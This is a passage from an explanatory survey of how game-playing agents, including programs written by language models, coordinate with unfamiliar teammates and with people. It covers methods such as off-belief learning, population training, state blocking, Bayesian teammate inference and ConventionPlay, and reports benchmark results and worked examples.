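Hu and colleagues prove that a reference policy, π₀, determines a single learned policy, π₁, once the designer fixes how random the agent's choices are. Separate training runs that start from the same reference policy should therefore produce the same agent. In Hanabi, agents trained from a random reference policy scored 20.92 in self-play, which indicates how well a team can score without conventions.

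The procedure can then repeat with π₁ as the new reference policy. A level-two agent expects its teammates to have acted sensibly, so if one avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the teammate knows a reason not to make it. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, level-four agents scored 24.12 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

In practice, the result also depends on the implementation. Those level-four agents averaged 19.70 with bots trained on human games, while a later version, trained with PPO to level six, averaged 14.92. The proof doesn't guarantee that the two versions will match, because they differed in both the learning algorithm and the number of levels.

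Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can generate moves that never happened, and every extra level requires more training computation. In longer games, if two players work out a useful signal as they play, an agent that treats past actions as random will ignore it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) call this under-coordination in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* and consider it less harmful than relying on a code the partner doesn't know.

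### Practising with many partners

Population methods prepare an agent for many ways of playing instead of trying to lead every designer to the same one. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains several agents by self-play and saves copies at different stages of training. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from this collection and learns to do well with them on average. The early copies play badly, so the new agent also gets practice with unskilled partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with 30 partners, three from each of ten training runs.

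Ten runs may produce ten similar partners, so other methods reward variety directly. Lupu and colleagues' trajectory diversity, also from 2021, favours populations whose members produce different sequences of play. Maximum-entropy population training adds a bonus to each step's reward:

r + αH(π̄),

where π̄ is the average of all the members' policies, H measures how evenly it spreads its choices, and α sets the size of the bonus. If two members both always choose A, H is 0. If one always chooses A and the other B, H is 0.69. But H is also 0.69 if both choose at random, so the bonus can't distinguish a population with two conventions from one with none.

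Whatever the method, the mix of training partners determines how much the agent learns to rely on a particular convention. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice does better by signalling than by showing the pet when more than 85% of partners share her code. If 90% of her training partners shared it, she would learn to signal, and would fail with a stranger who used the opposite code. Training with a population helps only if its conventions vary about as much as those of the partners the agent will meet.

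Cooperating with unfamiliar partners is hard in one game that Kang and colleagues tested. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, so ten self-play runs that each picked one at random would cover only about eight of them. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but 236 with agents from other runs. Ordinary self-play agents scored only 77 with agents from other runs.

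Chirra and colleagues object more generally that varied test partners, even ones an agent has never met, may not represent the partners it will face in reality. They therefore tested their own agents with the Hanabi bots based on human play.

### Blocking the usual route

Changing the game during training can also produce varied partners. In cross-environment training, agents practise self-play in many layouts, so habits that suit only one layout stop working. However, the designer must be able to generate those layouts, and Kang and colleagues trained these agents for 3 billion steps, compared with 30 million for most other methods.

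Kang and colleagues' own method, state blocking, leaves the game itself alone and changes only the reward. They pick a state s̃ from earlier play and penalise agents for getting close to it:

r̃ = r − α / (distance from s̃ + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In Overcooked, two cooks who usually pass on the left of a counter might learn to go round it on the right. They still prepare soup, but in a different and usually less efficient way.

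Two policies train at the same time. The first observes which states are blocked and learns to avoid them while playing with copies of itself. The second plays the original game for the original reward, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with partners that follow the first policy. It doesn't observe which states those partners are avoiding. Only the second policy plays in the final tests.

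Blocking the only plate dispenser would make partners useless, so Kang and colleagues estimate how much blocking each state would lower the expected return. They choose which state to block with probability proportional to e^(−βΔV), where ΔV is that loss and β rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first, all states are equally likely to be chosen. By the end, a state with a loss of 3 points is 5% as likely to be chosen as one with no loss.

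The table gives average cross-play scores in three Overcooked kitchens and the four-agent goal game. Cross-environment training doesn't appear in the last column because it requires changes to the game.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 32 | 41 | 10 | 77 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 140 | 236 |
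| Maximum-entropy population | 83 | 143 | 43 | 128 |
| Cross-environment training | 52 | 175 | 81 | – |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 160 | 957 |

In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the detour-taking partners, and to 69 without copies of the agent. State blocking also raised self-play scores there, from 158 to 246, so some of the improvement with strangers came from better cooking. Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states for each kitchen, which may inflate the method's scores.

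Their trial with 40 people is less open to that objection. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one for each of seven training methods in each of five kitchens, without knowing which method had produced the partner. Agents trained with state blocking outscored those trained with Fictitious Co-Play and the other methods in all five kitchens. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for teamwork.

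Every player could see everything in both games, so nobody needed a code. If half of Alice's partners in the cat-and-dog game were copies who shared Alice's code and the rest used either code equally often, partners would understand the signal 75% of the time. Alice would still show the pet, since 75% is below the 85% threshold, but would keep the private code if the penalty for showing the pet were more than 5 points instead of 3.

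### Programs written by language models

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had a language model write a program to choose a game agent's actions, instead of training the agent in the usual way. They gave the model a written description of the game, a workspace for writing and running code, and two hours. The model tested the program by pairing it with a copy of itself, then used the results to revise it. The model could not access the internet or the simulator's source code. The finished program played without the model's help, and each player in a team had only its own observations and memory.

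During those two hours, the model never encountered a program from another run, so it couldn't measure the cross-play score it had to maximise. According to its instructions, partners might use different strategies, roles and signals, and a high self-play score was not the goal. Each run started in a fresh workspace with a reworded version of the instructions.

In some runs, models had no unfamiliar partners available, so they wrote their own. In one kitchen, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners and found that some couldn't interpret its program's two-marker signal. It revised the program to try another signal if the partner left the pot empty or added the wrong ingredient.

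Other programs shared the recipe through the kitchen itself instead of using codes. In OvercookedV2's Demo Cook kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe. A program by Claude Opus 5 had that cook put the first ingredient into the shared pot, and the other cook then fetched more of it. Each cook worked out its role from the room it was in. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, a program by GPT-6 Astra pressed a button that displays the recipe. Each press deducts 5 points, but a correct dish adds 20 and a wrong one deducts 20. In the Test-Time kitchens, the cooks must establish a signal as they play.

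The table shows average cross-play scores, with separate runs of the same model as partners in the last two columns.

| Kitchen | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum-entropy population | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 47 | 1 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 13 | 11 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 4 | 46 | 4 | 137 | 134 |
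| Grounded Coordination Ring | −9 | 6 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | −3 | 6 | 4 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | −11 | 23 | 10 | 177 | 218 |

The best earlier result in the Demo Cook Simple kitchen was 112, from self-play agents that practised from saved starting points. The population methods' low scores often reflect a lack of skill more than conflicting conventions. For example, Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged only 22 in that kitchen even in self-play.

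The programs did not always work well together. In Test-Time Wide, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 in self-play but 120 in cross-play, where they were paired with programs from other runs. Weaker models did much worse, and GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged only 4 in cross-play there.

In Yokai, players inspect and move face-down cards, aiming to end the game with each colour in one connected group. In the easiest version, the best earlier cross-play score was Other-Play's 4.8, while GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0. Off-belief learning reached only 2.8 at level four. When players had imperfect memory, Other-Play scored at most 0.3, while the two models scored 6.5 and 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games. With 16 cards instead of 9, both models scored 8.0 and independent PPO scored 0.

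Feedback from test games accounts for part of this success. Revised programs beat the first ones submitted for testing in all 30 comparisons, across three models and ten games or kitchens. But GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of the ten even when it wrote a program in one step without feedback. Language models start with a lot of knowledge, while the other methods start with untrained networks, so the results compare ways of building an agent more than ways of learning.

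### Human conventions in words

Hanabi players often agree on conventions before they start. The H-group conventions, a written set used on the website hanab.live, include rules for telling whether a hint means "play this card" or "save it". For example, a hint about the card a player would otherwise discard next may be a request to keep it. Strangers would not all arrive at exactly this system by reasoning about the game's rules.

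Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written guide to the first level of these conventions and tested the resulting programs with two kinds of bot. One kind, Will-Hanabi, follows the same first level. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built the other in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained networks to imitate the players in more than 147,000 human games, then improved the networks through self-play with a penalty for departing from how the humans played. All those players used H-group conventions, but they mixed and adapted them.

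| Agent | Self-play | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level four | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
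| Hybrid, based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The guide brought the scores of both models' programs close to Will-Hanabi's self-play score of 21.05. It made no consistent difference with the bots trained on human games, perhaps because people don't keep to the first level.

Programs scored lower than trained networks in self-play, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing code that draws conclusions from a long history of play. Their hybrid method trains a network by self-play and adds a penalty when it gives a low probability to the action the program would choose:

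L = L_SP − λE[log π(a_code | h)].

Here L_SP is the usual self-play loss, a_code is the program's choice after history h, and λ is 0.2. The program guides the network towards the human conventions, and self-play makes the network better at using them. The hybrid had the highest scores in the table with both kinds of bot.

With three players, the guide also led programs to rely on each other in a move called the finesse. One player gives a hint about a card that isn't yet playable. The next player infers that they hold the card that has to be played first, and plays it without a hint about it. The move fails if the next player doesn't do this. GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the necessary hint at 43% of opportunities with the guide and 0.35% without it. The full sequence succeeded at 32% of opportunities with the guide and never without it.

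### Do copies of a model count as strangers?

Even without the guide, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored almost ten points more with Will-Hanabi than off-belief learning did. The model had probably already learned something about how people play. When Chirra and colleagues asked four models to explain H-group rules, the models' answers earned 83% to 89% of the available points. Two programs written by language models might therefore play well together because both models learned the same habits from human writing.

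Hayler and colleagues' experiments suggest that shared knowledge isn't enough. They had language models play a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the pet deducts 5 points but guarantees the remaining 5. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning treated a light as naturally meaning "cat", while GPT-5.2's treated it as a warning, and so as "dog". Models that wrote programs often matched the animals to the signals in order, with "cat" before "dog". Some put "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Many others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so "off" meant cat. In German, the order of the animals reverses, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically.

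Copies of one model did not reliably agree either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it showed the pet about 5% of the time instead of 75%. It turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information. It acted as if both copies shared an obvious code, but they had no consistent one.

A game can also have more than one obvious choice, and different models may pick different ones. In one game, models could pull a lever worth slightly more than the rest or one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. But in a small card game with only one natural way to pair letters and numbers, programs from different models matched almost perfectly.

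Models can coordinate better when given instructions than when left to their defaults. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short rule telling models to avoid any signal or role that they could swap for an equivalent one. With this rule, models consistently showed the pet. It reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2, but it also made them too cautious in games where they needed to invent a signal. Chirra and colleagues included similar advice in the instructions for every run, so their programs and partners shared that advice as well as a model.

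Two runs of one model are strangers in that neither has access to the other's program. But the same learned preferences shape both programs, so the runs are less independent than two training runs that start from random networks. Cross-play between different models is a better test, and Chirra and colleagues found that programs by different leading models also worked well together in OvercookedV2 and Yokai. Those models may still have learned from much of the same text.

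Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, and no model could draw one exactly. In two new kitchens, its programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for independent PPO. But models could still share ideas about how to use a kitchen they have never seen. People also rely on shared ideas when working with strangers, and this is a problem only when the partner doesn't share them.

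### What each approach takes for granted

All these methods prepare an agent before it meets its partner, so each depends on something the designer already has and on an assumption about the partner.

| Approach | What the designer needs | What the partner must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | A list of the game's symmetries | Avoids choices that depend on arbitrary labels |
| Off-belief learning | A simulator and an agreed reference policy | Reads actions in the same way, to a similar level |
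| Population methods | A varied collection of trained agents | Resembles someone in the collection |
| State blocking | Recorded states and suitable penalties | Has habits similar to the detours |
| Coding agents | Written rules and a highly capable model | Finds the same choices sensible |
| Coding agents with a guide | The partner's conventions in words | Follows those conventions |

The second column describes costs that a designer can see in advance. Assumptions in the third are harder to check before the partners meet.

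## How should an agent decide during play whether to rely on a particular teammate?

Once a game starts, an agent can check its assumptions about an unfamiliar teammate against what the teammate does. Joining unfamiliar teammates and adapting to them during play is called ad hoc teamwork.

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) illustrate the problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* with strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language.

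They also propose a test in which the tester takes a team that can do a task competently, replaces one member with the agent and records the team's score. The tester repeats this with many teams and tasks, does the same with a rival agent and compares the totals. The result depends on the pool of teammates. In the engage game, an agent that always attacks would do well if most teammates in the pool follow and badly if most don't.

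Stone and colleagues compare a complete ad hoc teammate to someone with a toolbox. The agent has a strategy for playing with each class of teammate and a method for identifying which class it has met.

### Updating beliefs about a teammate

The type-based method puts this idea into practice. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) defines a type as a rule for behaviour that gives the probability of each action after any history of play. A designer can write the types by hand or derive them from records of earlier games.

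The agent starts with a probability P(θ) for each type θ. After seeing the teammate take actions a₁, …, aₜ, it updates them:

P(θ | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(θ) × π_θ(a₁ | h₁) × … × π_θ(aₜ | hₜ),

where π_θ(aₖ | hₖ) is the probability that type θ would take action aₖ after history hₖ. The agent then chooses the action with the best expected result, weighting each type by its new probability, and repeats the process after the teammate's next action. Since each type covers the whole game, the agent can plan for situations it hasn't yet met with this teammate.

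According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), designers commonly give all teammate types the same starting probability. The survey also describes PLASTIC-Policy, a method that searches each earlier team's records for the moment most like the current one. It favours the team whose next recorded moment best matches what then happens in the current game.

Suppose a hero in the engage game, with individual rewards, has a teammate who is either reliable and follows 90% of attacks or unreliable and follows 20%. The hero considers the two types equally likely, so its first estimate of p is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which is below the reliance threshold of 0.6. The table shows how the estimate changes.

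| Seen so far | Chance that teammate is reliable | Estimate of p | Average reward for engaging | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 | Hold back |
| One follow | 0.82 | 0.77 | 5.5 | Engage |
| One failure | 0.11 | 0.28 | −4.4 | Hold back |
| Two follows | 0.95 | 0.87 | 7.3 | Engage |
| One follow, one failure | 0.36 | 0.45 | −1.0 | Hold back |

### What a trial is worth

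A hero that considers only the next reward will hold back at the start, because engaging is worth 1 and holding back is worth 2. It then never learns from its rewards which type of teammate it has. In a real team fight, watching the teammate wouldn't help much either, since a teammate can't follow an attack that nobody starts.

Attacking once as a trial costs 1 point on average. The teammate follows 55% of the time, and the hero then engages again for an average of 5.45. Otherwise, it holds back for 2. The next round is therefore worth

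0.55 × 5.45 + 0.45 × 2 = 3.9,

compared with 2 without the trial. The gain of 1.9 in the next round alone more than covers the cost. Over ten rounds, a hero that makes one trial and sticks to the choice it suggests averages 36.1 points, while one that always holds back gets 20. A hero that knew the type from the start would average 50.

The value of a trial depends on the hero's starting beliefs. If the hero thinks the teammate has only a 25% chance of being reliable, the trial loses 4.5 points and gains only 0.15 in each later round, so it takes 30 rounds to recover the loss. Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments that starting beliefs can significantly affect long-term results, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

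The hero can misjudge a teammate in either direction because of luck. An unreliable teammate follows the first attack one time in five, and the hero then attacks again. That second attack fails 80% of the time, and when it does, the hero's estimate drops to 0.45 and the hero stops attacking. A lucky first impression therefore usually leads to one more failed attack.

An unlucky first impression can last much longer. A reliable teammate fails to follow the first attack one time in ten. When this happens, the hero's estimate of the teammate's reliability falls to 0.28, and a successful second trial would raise it only to 0.45. If the hero stops attacking after the first failure, it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

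### A teammate outside the list

The probabilities of the types always add up to 1, even if every type is wrong. Suppose a lone attack loses 30 points instead of 10, which raises the threshold to 0.8, and the teammate actually follows 70% of attacks. After 70 follows and 30 failures, a hero that considers only the 90% and 20% types assigns almost all the probability to the 90% type. It expects an average of 6 points from engaging, but the actual average is −2, so it should hold back.

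*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) proposes a statistical test for such mistakes. The agent generates actions that a teammate of the supposed type might have taken, calculates how unusual the real actions are by comparison, and rejects the type if they are too unusual. In this example, a 90% type would follow about 90 attacks in 100, with a standard deviation of 3, so following only 70 is more than six standard deviations too low.

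A simple count works here because the type's probabilities never change. If they vary with the situation, the agent needs other measures, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test can combine several. An agent that keeps rejecting its hypothesis can form a new one or use a maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case result. In the engage game, the maximin strategy is to hold back.

The test checks the actions a teammate happens to take but doesn't provoke informative ones, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledge can be a drawback. For example, a hero that never attacks can't use the test to discover that its model of how the teammate responds to attacks is wrong.

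*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) replaces the list of types with a continuous vector, which a neural network computes from each teammate's behaviour so far. A new teammate doesn't have to match a type exactly, but the network generalises well only if the agent has previously met teammates who behaved similarly.

### A teammate that changes

The update formula gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. In the two-type example, each failure to follow an attack divides the odds that the teammate is reliable by 8, and each attack it follows multiplies them by 4.5. If a teammate fails to follow ten attacks and then learns to cooperate, it must follow 14 in a row to bring the odds back to even. A hero that uses only the last few fights would adjust sooner, but chance results would mislead it more easily.

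Albrecht and colleagues point out that a type can also be a program that learns. They study other ways of updating beliefs about teammates that switch between types, because multiplying all the probabilities can lead to wrong conclusions about such teammates.

Two adaptive teammates can also prevent each other from learning. If both heroes start with an estimate of 0.55 and consider only the next reward, both hold back, and neither gives the other a reason to change its estimate.

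### Unable or unwilling?

A teammate may fail to follow because it can't. Suppose its ultimate was on cooldown, and neither a reliable nor an unreliable teammate would attack without one. The failure was then equally likely with either type, so the hero should keep its estimate that the teammate is reliable at 0.55. A hero that ignores the cooldown lowers that estimate to 0.28 and may give up on a reliable teammate.

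In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) try to infer what a partner can do. They describe a partner with a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as chopping vegetables or carrying plates. After each task, the agent draws 500 possible lists and plans how the team would have done the task if the partner had the capabilities on each list. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened and uses them to estimate each capability.

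In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. The more capable of two simulated partners had to correct about 75% of the agent's actions at first, but less than 30% later.

The method was less useful in a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities. After five tasks, the agent was wrong about roughly two of the ten. It gave its simulated partners fewer impossible jobs, but two of the three kinds of partner still had to correct it about as often as before. Many plans in the game work equally well, so an agent that knows what a partner can do may still not know which plan the partner will choose.

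People's capabilities were harder to infer. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 people playing 225 games with certain actions disabled. For the three sets of disabled actions, the original method was wrong about 49%, 75% and 46% of the capabilities. A second version, which compared each game with up to 50 different plans for each list of capabilities, was wrong about 29%, 39% and 27%.

That is a large improvement over the first version, but the second may be little better than assuming people can do everything. Two of the sets disabled three of the ten capabilities, so that assumption would be wrong about 30% of the time. The inference also took place after the games, so the study doesn't show whether better estimates would have helped people and agents work together.

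### Does the teammate want the same thing?

Even a teammate that can help may have a different goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) tested this on a grid where two agents could earn 1 point each by meeting in a corner that both valued. Either could instead go to the centre alone for 0.2 points. Relying on the teammate therefore earns more on average if the chance of meeting is above 20%. The choice is final, because agents can't leave a corner or the centre once they reach it.

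An agent is over-collaborative if it pursues a joint goal that its teammate doesn't share, and under-collaborative if it ignores a joint goal that both could achieve. Agents trained with ordinary PPO went to the centre less than 30% of the time when they had no goal in common.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained one network to choose a goal and another to carry it out. In a foraging game with three kinds of fruit, their agents pursued achievable and rewarding goals more than 90% of the time. But they still collaborated too little when the teammate shared some or all of their goals.

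Adding a network that predicted the teammate's actions helped most when the teammate's goals were hard to see. It raised average returns by 5.5% when a visible cue showed those goals fairly clearly, 95% when the cue was very noisy, and 143% when there was no cue.

### Following the partner's strategy

In February 2026, Ni and colleagues published a method that identifies a partner's strategy and switches to a suitable response. They argue that a single agent trained with many partners often learns one compromise strategy and doesn't adapt to the partner it has.

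Ni and colleagues first train ten pairs of Overcooked agents, then test them in cross-play, where pairs swap partners. The similarity of two pairs is their cross-play score divided by the average of their self-play scores, so pairs that score 100 with their usual partners and 80 after a swap have a similarity of 0.8. An algorithm groups similar pairs, and the researchers train one specialist agent to cooperate with each group.

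The next step is called theory of mind, a term from psychology for reasoning about what others intend or believe. Here it means predicting the partner's next high-level action, such as taking an onion from a pile. Each group has its own prediction network, and one general network learns from all the groups. During play, the agent measures how far each group's predictions are from the general network's and uses the specialist for the closest group.

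For example, the general network might give an 80% chance that the partner will fetch an onion, while the networks for groups A and B give 70% and 20%. The distances from the general network's prediction are 0.03 for A and 0.83 for B, so A is the closer match at this step. The agent adds up these distances over the game and can change specialists at every step. It picks its first specialist at random because it has no evidence yet.

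Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven kitchens with ten partners not used in training. It matched or beat a single agent trained with all the training partners in six kitchens when agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the difficult Counter Circuit kitchen, its lead grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75.

The agent generally did better when it used more of the game's history and reconsidered its choice often, but the test partners didn't switch strategies during a game, so old evidence stayed relevant. The training also assumes that a partner's actions reflect its intentions, so a partner who picks up the wrong item by mistake could lead the agent to choose the wrong specialist.

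With this method, the agent follows its partner's convention. If the partner has a poor strategy, the agent tries to find the best response to it, even if the partner could learn a better strategy. In the engage game, the agent would hold back if its teammate always did.

### Steering the partner to a better strategy

An agent can sometimes earn more by changing what its teammate does. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. The teacher knows each option's average payoff. The learner can't choose the best option, and picks whichever of the others has the highest average so far.

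Suppose three options yield about 10, 8 and 3 points. The learner tried the 8-point option once and got only 2, so it keeps choosing the 3-point option. The teacher can give up about 2 points by choosing the 8-point option once instead of the 10-point option. If that choice yields 8, the option's observed average rises to 5. The learner then switches to it and gains about 5 more points on each later turn.

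*Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) developed this idea for two-player teams in which the better-informed agent tries to lead its teammate to the best joint result. In the 2010 example, the teacher knows how the learner will respond, but an agent with an unfamiliar teammate has to find out whether steering will work.

Suppose a teammate in the engage game has always held back, but might start attacking after seeing the hero attack twice. Compared with holding back, the two lone attacks lose 24 points in total, and each later joint attack gains 8. In a 20-round game, trying the two attacks raises the expected score if the chance that the teammate will adapt is above 1 in 6. In a five-round game, the hero breaks even only if the teammate is certain to adapt.

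### ConventionPlay

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to make this choice. Their October 2026 paper argues that agents usually learn to follow because their training partners never change conventions. ConventionPlay therefore adds adaptive partners with limited abilities, in three stages:

1. Agents train separately in self-play. An algorithm groups them into conventions according to how well they play with one another.
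2. Each of a new set of agents trains with partners from some of the conventions, but never all of them. It learns to adapt within that range.
3. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

The final agent gets no bonus for influencing its partner. It learns to test whether a partner will switch to a better convention because only some of its training partners will.

Sriraman and colleagues tested it in three games. In a matching game, two players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds and score only if they choose the same one. In a rendezvous game, they must meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five methods, passing it back and forth and switching tools.

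The table compares ConventionPlay's scores with the highest score among seven versions of five earlier methods when every convention had a different value. Scores are percentages of a fixed range for each game. Many partners couldn't follow the most valuable convention, so even a perfect agent would score below 100.

| Game | Partners | Best earlier method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
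| Matching | Adaptive, trained | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Matching | Adaptive, hand-written | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| Rendezvous | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Rendezvous | Adaptive, trained | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Rendezvous | Adaptive, hand-written | 27.9 | 36.6 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive, trained | 14.5 | 53.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive, hand-written | 24.8 | 58.6 |

In the matching game, one earlier method scored 48.1 with adaptive partners but only 29.0 with fixed ones. ConventionPlay did well with both because it steers partners that can adapt and follows those that can't.

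An agent has to test a partner to learn whether the partner will adapt. In the matching game, when a partner stuck to the least valuable action, ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six rounds before matching it, while most earlier methods matched it within one to three. When Sriraman and colleagues limited the number of rounds in which partners could adapt, ConventionPlay's advantage grew as they raised the limit.

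Earlier methods did especially badly with adaptive partners in Task-Relay because each player often waited for the other to commit to a method. Two agents that have learned only to follow can wait like this for a whole game. ConventionPlay was better at breaking the deadlock by committing first.

Sriraman and colleagues estimate that testing fixed partners lowers performance by 0–5% when conventions differ in value, but the loss could be larger. In a version of Task-Relay where only some ways of doing the task differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best earlier method scored 81.3.

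The trained adaptive partners in the tests also came from the same kind of procedure as those in training, which may favour ConventionPlay. The hand-written partners are a more independent test, and with them ConventionPlay had a large lead in Task-Relay but only a small one in the matching game. All three games had two players and at most eight conventions. Sriraman and colleagues also gave the grouping algorithm the number of conventions to find, which a designer may not know in a game like Dota 2.

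Sriraman and colleagues discuss Ni and colleagues' method but did not test it, and the two papers used different games and partners. *JaxAHT* (2026) describes this as a general problem in ad hoc teamwork, where results from different papers aren't comparable because researchers design their own test partners. It provides a shared set of test partners and recordings of people playing.

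## Can people and game agents rely on each other as teammates?

In April 2019, at the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI surprised the audience with a cooperative mode in which people and bots played on the same team. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, well-known Dota 2 figures played alongside three bots at the event, and 18,689 people tried the mode when OpenAI opened it to the public the following week.

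OpenAI had trained the system only with copies of itself as teammates. OpenAI had earlier considered putting people and agents on the same team but assumed that this would need dedicated training. The system's heroes could still play beside people, so at least some of what they had learned carried over. Test players told OpenAI that they felt supported and enjoyed the games.

Sheever, a Dota 2 commentator who played in the mode, said that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". She said the bot had assumed she knew what she was doing, which she didn't, and that human teammates rarely showed such faith in her. But the fully shared rewards could have produced this behaviour without any judgement about Sheever, since a bot lost little by sacrificing itself for a teammate, and in training that teammate was always a copy of itself. If her account is right, the bot overestimated her and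 was wrong to rely on her, even if it felt pleasant.

OpenAI could have tested whether the heroes relied on people sensibly by pairing them with dependable and undependable players and comparing the risks the heroes took, but its announcement describes no such test. Wins by mixed teams wouldn't show this either. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that such teams may have done well in Dota 2 and capture the flag because the bots were individually strong. People may have rated the capture-the-flag agents favourably for the same reason.

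### Score, preference and reliance

Studies of mixed teams can measure the team's score, whether people would want to play with the agent again, and whether people rely on the agent when it is reliable. These measures can give different results. Suppose Anna and Ben each play the engage game, with individual rewards, beside two agents. One agent follows 90% of attacks and the other follows 30%. Attacking is worth 8 points on average with the reliable agent and −4 with the unreliable one, and holding back is always worth 2. Anna attacks equally often with both agents, while Ben attacks more often with the reliable one.

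| | Attacks with reliable agent | Attacks with unreliable agent | Average reward, reliable agent | Average reward, unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 70% | 70% | 6.2 | −2.2 |
| **Ben** | 90% | 10% | 7.4 | 1.4 |

Both score higher with the reliable agent and would probably prefer it, so a study that recorded only scores and preferences could miss that Anna treats the two agents alike. She relies too much on the unreliable agent, losing an average of 6 points each time she attacks, and too little on the reliable one, missing out on 6 points each time she holds back.

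The usual test, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), is to change how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures two errors, over-reliance and under-reliance. In its experiments, people made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and could change their minds. Both measures cover only cases where the recommendation differed from the person's first decision. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people adopted, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that they rejected.

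These fractions depend on how each decision turned out, but a well-judged attack can still fail. A study of team fights should therefore compare people's choices with the agent's overall reliability.

Finding out whether people rely on an agent requires watching what they do, not just asking how much they trust it. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, cites an experiment in which assertive wording made people rely more on an AI without trusting it more. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires, one about how cooperative a partner seemed and the other about feeling like a team. In three studies with 409 people, including one with a cooperative card game, the answers distinguished better partners from worse ones. But the questionnaires are designed to measure how people experience cooperation,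 not its results.

### Cooking with an agent that expects a copy

Carroll and colleagues explain why an agent trained by self-play can do well against people but poorly as their teammate. In their competitive example, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent assumes its partner will choose the best move and expects 8 points, but gets 1 when the person chooses another.

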